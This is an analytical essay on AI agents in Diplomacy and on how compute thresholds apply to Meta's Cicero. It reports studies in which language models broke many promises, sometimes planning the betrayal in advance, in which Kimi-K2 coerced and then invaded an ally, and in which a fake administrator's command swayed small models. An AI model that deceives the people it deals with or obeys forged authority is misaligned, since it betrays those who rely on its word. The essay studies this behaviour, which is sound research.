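The way the harness presents the game can affect how well a model plays. The baseline list of legal orders leaves out support for other players' units, and the instructions tell the model to work those orders out itself. Such support is the main form of cooperation in Diplomacy, so the list makes it easier to act alone than to help an ally. The published example of a board description also lists Tyrolia as a nearby supply center, though Tyrolia has no supply center. The error may be only in the example, but if it also appeared during play, it would have misled every model.

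*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lists the legal moves, but a model that proposes illegal ones may retry only ten times before it loses the game. A model that has trouble with the notation would therefore lose some turns in the other test and possibly the whole game in *SPIN-Bench*.

### Twenty games as France

In the main benchmark, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Games ran until 1925 unless someone won first. Duffy and colleagues scored them as

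score = years survived + centers held + years remaining after a win.

The published scores make sense if the years count from 1900. France then gets 25 + 10 = 35 for surviving to the end with 10 centers, and 25 + 18 + 7 = 50 for winning with 18 centers in 1918.

| Model | Developer | Average score | Score minus 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 16.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 15.6 |
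| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 14.5 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 10.4 |
| Command A | Cohere | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | OpenAI | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | Alibaba | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 6.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 6.1 |
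| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 4.4 |

Larger models generally did better. The three lowest-scoring models have 12, 24 and 30 billion parameters. But Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored higher than Qwen3, which has 235 billion but uses only 22 billion at a time. OpenAI and Google have not disclosed the sizes of several of the other models. Duffy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.65 between Diplomacy scores and Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes on models' answers, so the ratings account for about 42% of the variation in scores. They do not calculate a correlation with size.

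The researchers also found smaller gaps between models than on other language benchmarks, and suggest that strategic skill may level off at a modest model size. The scoring formula alone could create this impression, because France gets 25 points just for surviving. Without those points, o3's average is nearly four times Gemma's. Gemma's remaining 4.4 points are slightly less than an equal share of the 34 centers, even though it played the strongest power on the board against small models.

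The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. If errors are independent, a player with ten units gives a fully valid set of orders 54% of the time at a 6% error rate and 22% of the time at 14%. Error rates usually rose as models gained units, but o3's hardly did. Many models, especially the smaller ones, also ordered more than half of their units to hold.

### Whether talking makes strong models play worse

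o3 and Kimi-K2 had nearly equal scores, but the other players' labels for o3 were much friendlier, even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether good relations were holding it back by making it reluctant to take centers from its allies. They ran the benchmark again without negotiation, and o3 then led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, a gap that would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the two were equally strong. With negotiation, its lead was 0.65.

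That explanation is reasonable, but o3's lead may not have changed. The margins in the table fit the published significance test if they are 95% confidence intervals. If so, o3's true lead with negotiation could be anywhere from about −4 to +5.5 points, and 3.1 is well within that range. It would take many more games to show that negotiation narrowed the lead.

Yao and colleagues report something similar for o1, an earlier OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. o1 solved 58.6% of their planning puzzles, while the smaller o1-mini solved 13.2%. But they found o1's reasoning could become less coherent when it had to deal with many other players.

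The cause may be longer input rather than bargaining, because every message adds to the model's prompt. Duffy and colleagues found that models gave fewer successful orders as the prompt grew, and that removing the record of earlier turns, which Devstral-Small tended to copy, improved its orders. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving a model irrelevant messages of the same length, like the random messages in the games among copies of Cicero. OpenAI has since released much stronger models than o1 and o3, so these findings may no longer apply to its best ones.

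### Better instructions for the same model

The small models scored low partly because Duffy and colleagues kept the benchmark's instructions simple to avoid influencing how the models played. They separately wrote three increasingly aggressive versions. In the first, they told models to support their own attacks before anyone else's. In the second, they argued that even a failed move forces an enemy to defend. In the third, they required a model to state how many centers it would capture and told it that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards".

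| Instructions | Share of Mistral Small's orders that were holds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.9% |
| First version | 45.8% |
| Second version | 40.8% |
| Third version | 24.1% |

Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France with the third version of the instructions, and three of ten with the baseline. If the instructions made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur about 2% of the time. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so the baseline result had seriously underestimated how well the model could play.

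The researchers replayed single turns 30 to 120 times to find out which changes helped, using about an eightieth of the text that full games would have needed. More of Devstral-Small's orders succeeded when the prompt repeated the legal moves in a short list, and when it explained support orders and included twelve examples. Oddly, explaining support orders mainly improved ordinary moves.

Large models can benefit in the same way. Every's *To improve LLMs coach them like athletes in an arena*, an account of the same project, reports that instructions to play more aggressively turned GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender". A poor result with one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability, whatever its size.

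### Training a language model to choose orders

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on examples of a particular task, whereas instructions leave them unchanged. DipLLM, the no-press agent that Xu and colleagues built from a general language model, shows how much fine-tuning can improve play.

The researchers had DipNet play games and used piKL to estimate the value of possible sets of orders. They converted the results into text and trained DipLLM on it. Like DipNet, DipLLM writes one order at a time, so it never has to compare whole sets of orders.

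Each unit's training target has to reflect what the other units might do. Suppose a player has two armies, and the planning calculation gives their joint orders the following invented weights.

| First army | Second army | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Supports the attack | 6 |
| Attacks | Holds | 1 |
| Holds | Offers support anyway | 1 |
| Holds | Holds | 2 |

The two sets in which the first army attacks have a total weight of 7 out of 10, so DipLLM should write "attack" 70% of the time. After writing "attack", it should choose support for the second army six times out of seven. Multiplying the two gives 60%, the supported attack's share in the original calculation. Xu and colleagues prove that this works in general if the value of a unit's order is the logarithm of the summed weights of all the sets that contain it. A real position has too many sets to add up, so they estimate the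 sum from a sample.

They also tested the two parts of the method separately, with one agent playing six copies of DipNet. An equal share is 14.3%.

| How the model writes orders | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All units at once | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| One unit at a time | 9.9% | 29.4% |

Without fine-tuning, the model played poorly even when it wrote one order at a time. Its score tripled after training on piKL's values. Trained on data from only 100 games, it did better than a DipNet given further training on the same games, and with 500 games its lead was 6.7 points.

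DipLLM also did well against Cicero in silent games. When each agent played without search against six copies of an opponent from a mixed pool, also without search, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. In a direct match, one DipLLM without search faced six Ciceros with search. It won more than a seventh of the games regardless of how many search iterations Cicero used, and took only 10% to 20% of Cicero's time per turn.

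These results provide little evidence of Cicero's strength in the game it was built for. Its value function assumes that rivals coordinate in private, which had already hurt its performance in Meta's tests among agents that planned independently. Xu and colleagues' table of results does not include Diplodocus, Meta's agent built for no-press play. Older search programs also remain hard to beat, judging by published scores. SearchBot scored 51.1% against six DipNets in 2020, well above DipLLM's 29.4%, though the two tests may have used different settings.

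DipLLM's training data is estimated at 1.5% of Cicero's, based on how many graphics processors each project used, up to 448 of them in Cicero's case. DipLLM also relied on work that others had already done. It learned from values that piKL had calculated using a policy trained on human games and a value function from earlier self-play. DipLLM shows that a language model can learn strong play from little data when it has an existing planner to learn from, but not that it could have reached the same level without one.

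### Writing messages more like a person's

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied the other half of the game. They defined eight tactics that a message might use:

- discussing moves
- sharing information about other players
- giving reasons
- building rapport
- apologizing
- paying compliments
- expressing personal thoughts
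- offering reassurance

Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, labeled the messages in about 4,000 human games. The researchers had first compared several models' labels with their own on 128 messages, and Qwen3-8B's labels matched theirs most closely.

All eight tactics correlated positively with gaining centers in the same year. Discussion of moves had the strongest correlation, 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in gains. Models that used the tactics to predict gains were right 61% of the time, against 50% for a simple baseline. Active players write more of everything, and the number of sentences a player sent correlated strongly with each tactic. Players with more units also have more to discuss. Li and colleagues accounted for this by comparing winners and losers who held the same number of centers, and winners still used more tactics. But these comparisons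 can't show that a losing player would have won by writing differently.

The researchers then took 1,000 points from human games at which a player had to answer a message, and had three models write the replies. The models had 8 to 24 billion parameters. For each reply, the judge marked which of the eight tactics it contained, and the researchers divided each mark by the number of sentences. The averages form a list of eight numbers, **m** for the model and **h** for people. One measure of the difference between them is the cosine distance,

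1 − (**m** · **h**) / (|**m**| |**h**|),

which is zero when both use the tactics in the same proportions. With only two tactics, suppose that people average 0.4 for discussing moves and 0.2 for rapport, and a model averages 0.5 and 0.1. The distance is 1 − 0.22/0.228, or about 0.035. A second measure, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists, also grows when a model simply writes longer replies, because dividing by more sentences lowers all its averages.

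Magistral, the largest of the three models, came closest to human style. An 8-billion-parameter model was the furthest from it. That model had learned to reason from a larger model's output, which was mostly in mathematics and programming, according to Li and colleagues. All three differed from people in how they used personal thoughts and reassurance. After fine-tuning on 18,420 human messages from turns in which the sender went on to gain centers, all three moved closer to human style, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies.

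No one played a game with the fine-tuned models, so it is unknown whether they would win more. There is reason to doubt it, because Cicero's language model also learned to write from human games, and Meta still had to add intents to keep its messages consistent with its plans. A small model that sounds more like a person could still give away its plans or promise something it can't deliver.

### Scoring broken promises and lies

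General-purpose language models broke 35% to 51% of their promises in Duffy and colleagues' games, though the counting method matters as much here as it did for Cicero. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o looked for promises in the messages, and a second copy judged whether the sender's next orders kept them. The researchers checked the labels on 50 messages by running GPT-4o at three levels of randomness, and the results agreed 84% of the time. This check measures whether GPT-4o labels messages consistently, not whether its labels are correct.

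The rates varied greatly with the type of promise. Each model played eight games.

| Model | Stay neutral | Not attack, or protect | Join an attack | Support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

A player can usually keep a promise to stay neutral by doing nothing, but keeping a promise to attack or give support requires the right order. The harness did not list support for other players' units, and models often got such orders wrong or left their units on hold, so some of the broken promises in the last two columns are probably mistakes. The first two columns are better evidence of unreliability. Gemini and Kimi-K2 broke promises to attack or support at similar rates, but Kimi-K2 broke promises of neutrality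 or peace nearly three times as often.

In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies and let a French army into Tuscany. Italy complied. The deal was made in 1906, and France invaded in 1908. Kimi-K2's diary describes the army in Tuscany as well placed to threaten Italy, but the entry appears to date from 1908. It shows why France attacked, but not whether France already intended to attack when it made the deal. The published examples of Cicero's betrayals leave the same question unanswered.

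*When Agents Lie* addresses this gap with six simpler games that groups of models played for ten rounds. Each model first wrote a private plan, then announced what it would do, then acted, so the researchers could check whether a model that broke its word had planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, the private plan had already called for breaking it in more than 90% of cases. For GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the figure was above 96% in two of the games. One was a version of the diner's dilemma, in which friends who split a bill are each tempted to order something expensive. The rate changed with the conditions, so it is not a fixed trait of a model.

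The same test would work in Diplomacy, since the harness already prompts models to record which agreements they intend to keep. But a chat model's written plan is weaker evidence than Cicero's logged intents, because Cicero's planner determined its orders, while a chat model may give orders that don't match the plan in its diary.

Small models are also easy to mislead. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which six copies of Mistral Small labeled Turkey an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy. A fake administrator's command to obey succeeded about as often as the best of these methods and changed the labels more than twice as much. The experiment didn't measure the orders the models gave, so some that became friendlier to Turkey might still have attacked it.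 These models had no planner like Cicero's to protect them from false messages.

Newer models have shown skill at deception in another game. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had language models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team must avoid discovery while its leader kills the other players one by one. Patel saw models coordinate elaborate bluffs and expose those of others, though they still had weaknesses in long-term strategy. Blanco (2026) reports in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* that the models played 386 games, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. In a two-player game, a lead that large would mean winning about 92% of the time.

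Such a ranking doesn't show which model is more dishonest, because the rules assign some players to the evil team, and those players have to lie to win. Nobody has to lie in Diplomacy, so a model's broken promises there are better evidence of how it behaves when it has a choice.

### Small models and the missing match with Cicero

Small models played worse than large ones when researchers only gave them instructions, but that doesn't mean they can't play well. The distinction matters for proposals to regulate AI by the amount of computation used in training. Devstral-Small went from three wins in ten to nine in ten without any training. DipLLM went from below an equal share to twice an equal share after learning from a planner. Cicero, whose language model was about a ninth the size of Devstral-Small, averaged 25.8% against people.

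None of these examples shows that a small language model can hold its own in a full game with people by relying on its own reasoning. Devstral-Small played against other language models, DipLLM never negotiated, and Cicero depended on a planner. The large models in these studies haven't been shown to do it either, because Duffy and colleagues leave games with people to future work. Nor do the results show whether o3 would have beaten Cicero, because the large models played a single power, were scored with a different formula, and faced opponents that Cicero never played.

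A direct comparison is feasible because Meta released Cicero's networks. Researchers could play one language model against six Ciceros, then one Cicero against six copies of the language model, with negotiation allowed and each program rotating through all seven powers. Scores in Meta's simulations varied so much from game to game that researchers would need about 260 games for each program to detect a difference of 5 percentage points reliably. At the prices Duffy and colleagues paid, 260 games with o3 would have cost about $3,250. Games with people would be more informative but harder to arrange, and paying six people $70 each per game, the minimum rate in the 24-game study of Cicero, would cost about $109,000 for 260 games.

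## Cicero's computation and the limits proposed since 2023

Since 2023, governments have written rules that single out advanced AI models by their training compute. Cicero would fall far below the main thresholds for general models. The implications depend on how much computation the whole program used and what else it needed.

### What "2.7 billion parameters" leaves out

The language model's published size can be checked by adding up its parts. Shuster and colleagues built R2C2 from 22 encoder layers, which read the input, and 22 decoder layers, which write the output. Given the widths they report, each encoder layer has about 50 million parameters and each decoder layer about 67 million, so the layers contain 2.58 billion. The table that represents 51,200 words and word pieces adds 0.1 billion, for a total of about 2.7 billion.

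But Cicero ran other networks alongside the language model during a game. Bakhtin and colleagues list 19 that they built on BART-large, an older language model with about 0.4 billion parameters.

| Networks running during play | Number | Parameters in total |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1 | 2.7 billion |
| Nonsense classifiers | 16 | 6.5 billion |
| Message timing | 1 | 0.4 billion |
| Prediction of what people discuss | 1 | 0.4 billion |
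| Anchor policy | 1 | 0.4 billion |
| Policy and value networks from self-play | 2 | About 0.01 billion |

The total is about 10.4 billion, nearly four times the usual figure. Most of it belongs to classifiers that only reject messages.

The last row is an estimate. The self-play networks have ten blocks with a width of 224. Each block needs about 200,000 parameters for attention, the operation that relates regions of the map to one another, and 50,000 for the layer after it, so the ten blocks have about 2.5 million. The part that produces orders adds roughly 0.8 million, and its tables of possible orders probably add a few million more. These networks, on which all of Cicero's lookahead depended, therefore make up about a thousandth of the program.

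Diplodocus used the same ten-block design when it finished first in the no-press tournament. Training its anchor policy also took little compute. Bakhtin and colleagues report 390 rounds of 270 batches of 16,000 items each. If each item was one position, the training took between 2 and 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, several thousand times less than R2C2's.

Cicero used far more hardware during play than these sizes suggest. Six machines each handled the conversation with one rival, and a seventh kept the orders up to date. If all seven matched the one that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, with eight V100 graphics processors and 80 processor cores, Cicero would have had 56 V100s, and a two-hour game would have taken 112 V100-hours.

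Writing a message took 10 to 30 seconds on one of these machines. In 20 seconds, eight V100s at 30% of their top speed perform about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. The language model needs only about 10¹³ to read a full input once, so a message could cost some 500 times as much as a single reading. The rest went into planning, writing alternatives and filtering them. (The processors may well have been less busy than this assumes.)

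### How much computation the training took

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, describes two ways to estimate training compute. One is to count operations:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Each parameter accounts for about two operations when the model processes a token, and four more during training to calculate how to adjust that parameter. The other way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reach in practice, typically 30% to 50%.

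Shuster and colleagues do not state how many tokens R2C2 processed, which rules out the first method. They do report that training took 128 V100s about 25 days. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so at 30% of that speed the total is

3,200 chip-days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 1.0 × 10²² FLOP.

Working backward through the first formula gives about 640 billion tokens, or 1.3 million for each of the 500,000 training steps, which is plausible. Even running at full speed the whole time, the chips could not have performed more than 3.5 × 10²² operations. If the researchers used 32-bit numbers, which a V100 processes more slowly, the true figure is lower.

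*Compute-intensive models*, a database of large training runs, lists OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2,000 times R2C2's total. It lists xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 45,000 times R2C2's total.

R2C2 was only the starting point, and Meta did not publish running times for the later stages. We can still make an upper estimate by generously assuming that each later training step took as long as one of R2C2's, 4.3 seconds.

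| Stage | What Meta reported | Further assumption | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 128 V100s for about 25 days | None | 1.0 × 10²² |
| Training the language model on Diplomacy | 256 V100s, 100,000 steps | None | 0.4 × 10²² |
| Twenty BART-large models, including the one that labeled intents | 128 V100s and 250,000 steps for each of three | The other 17 cost as much | 10.4 × 10²² |
| Self-play | 256 processors in a sample command | 30 days on V100s | 2.5 × 10²² |

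The sum is 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The figure in the third row is probably much too high, because a BART-large model has less than a sixth of R2C2's parameters and a classifier may need far fewer steps. But the table omits BART's original training, the models that produced faulty messages for the classifiers, and experiments that Meta abandoned.

Self-play is the least certain part of the computation estimate. The sample command comes from ALLAN-DIP's copy of the code and does not specify how long the training ran. But it would have had to run for a very long time to change how Cicero compares with the proposed limits, since 256 V100s at full speed would need almost ten years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

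Counting parameters and tokens can also underestimate computation when a system learns through self-play. For the two-player version of DORA, Bakhtin and colleagues used 192 V100 GPUs, of which four updated the networks and 188 played games to generate training data. An estimate based on the networks' size and the positions they trained on would leave out nearly all of this computation.

### Bluffing at lower cost: poker and Stratego

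Other programs have beaten strong players at games of hidden information with less computation than Cicero used. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019), plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned its basic strategy by self-play in eight days on one 64-core server without graphics processors, which would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. During play, it used two ordinary processors to look ahead from the current hand.

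Brown and Sandholm tested their poker program Pluribus over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Its training took 12,400 core-hours. Even at a generous 100 billion operations per second per core, that comes to about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of R2C2's total.

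In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues described DeepMind's Stratego agent, DeepNash, in 2022. It trained on a large cluster and won 84% of its ranked online games against people. Three years later, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues trained a stronger agent, Ataraxos, for a few thousand dollars. It won 15 and lost one of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, one of the most successful players in the game's history.

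If Ataraxos cost $5,000 and its developers rented H100 chips at $2.50 an hour, they used 2,000 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP at 30% of top speed. This estimate is rough, but the fall in cost between the two Stratego agents does not depend on it. A fixed limit on compute would have allowed much stronger play in 2025 than in 2022.

Both games reward bluffing, and these agents learned to bluff without human examples. A player who bets heavily on a weak hand wants the others to believe the hand is strong. If bluffing counts as deception, a program could learn to deceive for less than $150 in 2019, and no practical limit on computation would prevent it.

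But neither game requires a program to gain anyone's cooperation, and neither agent had to use language. Cicero did both. Apart from self-play, nearly all the computation in the estimate above went to networks that read or wrote messages.

### The thresholds in law

The main rules set thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column compares these thresholds with a generous estimate of Cicero's total computation, 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

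| Rule | Threshold | Main consequence | Multiple of Cicero's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Developers had to report training runs and safety tests to the government | 700 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its developer must test for and reduce that risk | 70 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10²⁶ | Developers must report serious safety incidents, and the largest must publish their safety plans | 700 |
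| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10²⁶ | Large developers have similar duties | 700 |

President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. These rules impose duties such as testing and reporting for models above the limit, but don't forbid anyone to train them.

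The executive order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use the same number as a sign that a model able to generate text or images is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also uses 10²³ as its cutoff for "large-scale" models. Cicero could conceivably have reached only this threshold, and only if a regulator counted all its networks together and the generous assumptions were right.

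A regulator would probably not add up the computation used to train Cicero's separate models, because the laws apply to individual models. Under the AI Act's preamble, a model's total includes computation used to improve it before release, such as fine-tuning and producing synthetic data. Self-play games would therefore presumably count toward the networks that learned from them, but Cicero's classifiers and language model did not. A developer can thus build a capable system from many parts that are each small.

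Cicero would fall outside these laws even if its training had used enough computation to meet their thresholds, because it could only play Diplomacy. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk cover general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and California's law similarly covers models designed for general use. Lowering the threshold to 10²² FLOP would bring in many ordinary chatbots but still exclude Cicero.

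### The case against relying on training compute

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds as governments now use them are likely to fail. Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

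Cicero is good evidence for part of this argument. Its scores against people and its misleading promise to England show that, in 2022, a system could combine strategic skill with persuasive language without a very large model.

Some of Cicero's skill came from computation during games, which thresholds on training don't include. Two models trained with the same amount of computation fall on the same side of such a threshold, even if one answers at once and the other searches for half a minute on eight processors. Planning accounted for much of Cicero's strength in Meta's simulated games, though training supplied the value function that made planning useful.

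Tools outside the model can also make up for size. Shuster and colleagues built R2C2 for a system that searches the web before it answers, and compared a version of that system with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on subjects in the news in January 2022. Human raters found invented facts in 42% of the smaller system's answers and 62% of GPT-3's, though GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because it could not look anything up. This is a problem for a rule based on training computation, since a small model with the right information can be more useful than a large one without it.

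Training compute matters even less once a developer releases a model. ALLAN-DIP offers Cicero's trained networks for download, along with a program that uses them to advise human players. Running the program requires suitable hardware but no model training.

Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta write that someone could use Cicero's method of controlling messages to teach a person a new skill or to defraud them. They recommend more research on safeguards before anyone uses the technology in real applications.

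### The case for keeping the thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. Compute correlates with a general-purpose model's abilities. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider can check it, whereas no one can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. They want regulators to use it to choose which models to examine, and then to decide what the developer must do based on the examination.

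Cicero is a weak counterexample given that purpose. A filter for general models fails if it misses a small model with broad and dangerous abilities, and Cicero could not write a computer program, explain a chemical reaction or negotiate the price of a used car. The AI Act also has a partial remedy for models the filter misses. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it.

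Compute thresholds do not test for deception. A language model far smaller than Cicero's can produce a false sentence, and Cicero's false message about having a girlfriend required no planning. A rule meant to cover every model that can produce false statements would therefore have to cover nearly all language models.

A more direct alternative would be to regulate the behavior. Park and colleagues, who accused Cicero of deception, propose that regulators treat any AI system capable of deception, including specialized systems, as high-risk or unacceptable by default. This would cover Cicero regardless of its size. Taken literally, it would also cover Pluribus and most chatbots, so regulators would need to specify which deceptions matter. That depends heavily on where people use a system, since a bluff in poker, for example, harms nobody who agreed to play.

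Disclosure rules avoid this problem because they apply to how a system is used. Bakhtin and colleagues cite a 2018 California law that requires automated accounts to identify themselves in some commercial and political settings. The law might not have applied to a board game, but it would apply to a sales agent built like Cicero, even one that used a thousandth of the computation.

### Whether the method would work outside Diplomacy

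Cicero's small size is worrying mainly if someone could build a similar program for a setting that matters more. Cicero had advantages that such a program might lack: 125,261 recorded human games, fixed rules, an exact simulator and a team that included expert players.

More computation could not have replaced the records. Bakhtin and colleagues write that in games involving cooperation, self-play alone does not guarantee good results with people "even with *infinite* compute and memory". DORA's weak results against people fit this. According to the same paper, methods that used no human data had succeeded at cooperating with people only in simplified settings.

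Records like these are rare because they have to contain both what people said in private and what they then did, in a form that a program can compare. A company's emails might show a promise to deliver goods by March, but not whether the sender had already decided to deliver them elsewhere. Meta could label intents because every turn ended with a complete list of orders, but it did not release the human conversations. ALLAN-DIP notes that outsiders with enough computing power could repeat the self-play from the released networks, but that the code for learning from human games is of little use without the data. Data would therefore be a bigger obstacle than compute for anyone trying to rebuild Cicero from scratch.

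The simulator mattered at least as much. To make one plan, Cicero ran 256 iterations for each of six rivals, simulating the turn 1,536 times. The rules determine the result of every set of orders, so each result was certain. Self-play used the same simulator for all its games. Bakhtin and colleagues found that adding the distributional form of piKL to networks trained only on human games did not improve an agent's score over ordinary search. The score improved when the networks had also learned from self-play with that form of piKL. Without a simulator, a developer would lose both the lookahead and the self-play that provides most of its benefit.

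An approximate simulator would help less than one might expect, because a planner tends to choose the options that the simulator overrates. Suppose a program compares 35 equally good options using a simulator whose estimates have random errors of typically 2 percentage points. The best-looking option will then seem about 4 points better than it is, which in Diplomacy is more than a quarter of an equal share among the seven players. Cicero's value function also made such errors, but it evaluated the position that the orders would actually produce.

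The fixed rules also let Cicero represent plans precisely, as lists of legal orders called intents. Bakhtin and colleagues report that this spared the language model most of the work of learning which moves were legal and sensible. A politician's promise to support a bill "in some form" cannot be written as such a list. Even in Diplomacy, intents could not express a lasting alliance or a general promise not to attack, and several of the disputed cases of deception involved these commitments.

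A good deal of expert work went into details that would not carry over to a new setting. Experts marked about 3,270 messages as sensible or not to build and test the nonsense filter. Off-the-shelf classifiers for offensive language would not have worked, because "Let's attack France" is a normal message in Diplomacy. The researchers instead added hostile phrases from the game records to an existing list of offensive words. The records did not include when turns began and ended, so the timing network often scheduled messages too close to the deadline or after it, and the team replaced its predictions with a fixed delay. Another setting would have its own problems of this sort, and each would need someone who understood it.

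There is some evidence that individual parts of Cicero transfer, since piKL has also worked in chess, Go and the cooperative card game Hanabi. But all three games share two of Cicero's main advantages, exact rules and perfect simulation. The published work on Cicero includes no test of the full combination of parts in a setting without those advantages.

General-purpose language models approach the problem from the other side. They played Diplomacy with no human games to learn from and no planner, and some of those that broke their promises were small. A model with 24 billion parameters, the size of Devstral-Small, could train on 69 trillion tokens before it reached 10²⁵ FLOP:

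10²⁵ / (6 × 24 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.9 × 10¹³.

That is nearly twice the 36 trillion Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models, which were trained on an unusually large amount of text. Models of this size can therefore stay below the EU's threshold and still negotiate, make promises and break them, and unlike Cicero, they can do so in many settings. They are better evidence than Cicero that a limit on training compute will not keep small models from behaving deceptively, though so far they have shown much less strategic skill when given simple instructions.

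A language model might also gain skill from an existing planner. DipLLM learned strong no-press play from values that such a planner had calculated, and a developer could try the same wherever a planner exists. General models can do some of the work that Cicero's team did by hand. For example, GPT-4o searched for broken promises in Duffy and colleagues' games, a task close to the labeling that Meta trained a special network to do. If such models could also write a reliable simulator for a new setting, or imitate the people in it well enough to replace human records, Cicero's method would be much easier to copy.

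Neither is certain. In its own tests, Cicero scored about twice as much against agents trained to copy human players as against real ones, so a program that practiced only on imitations might learn mainly how to exploit their weaknesses. A convincing test would be to use Cicero's method to build a small program for a negotiation with no exact simulator and few records, then measure how well it did against people who had something to lose.
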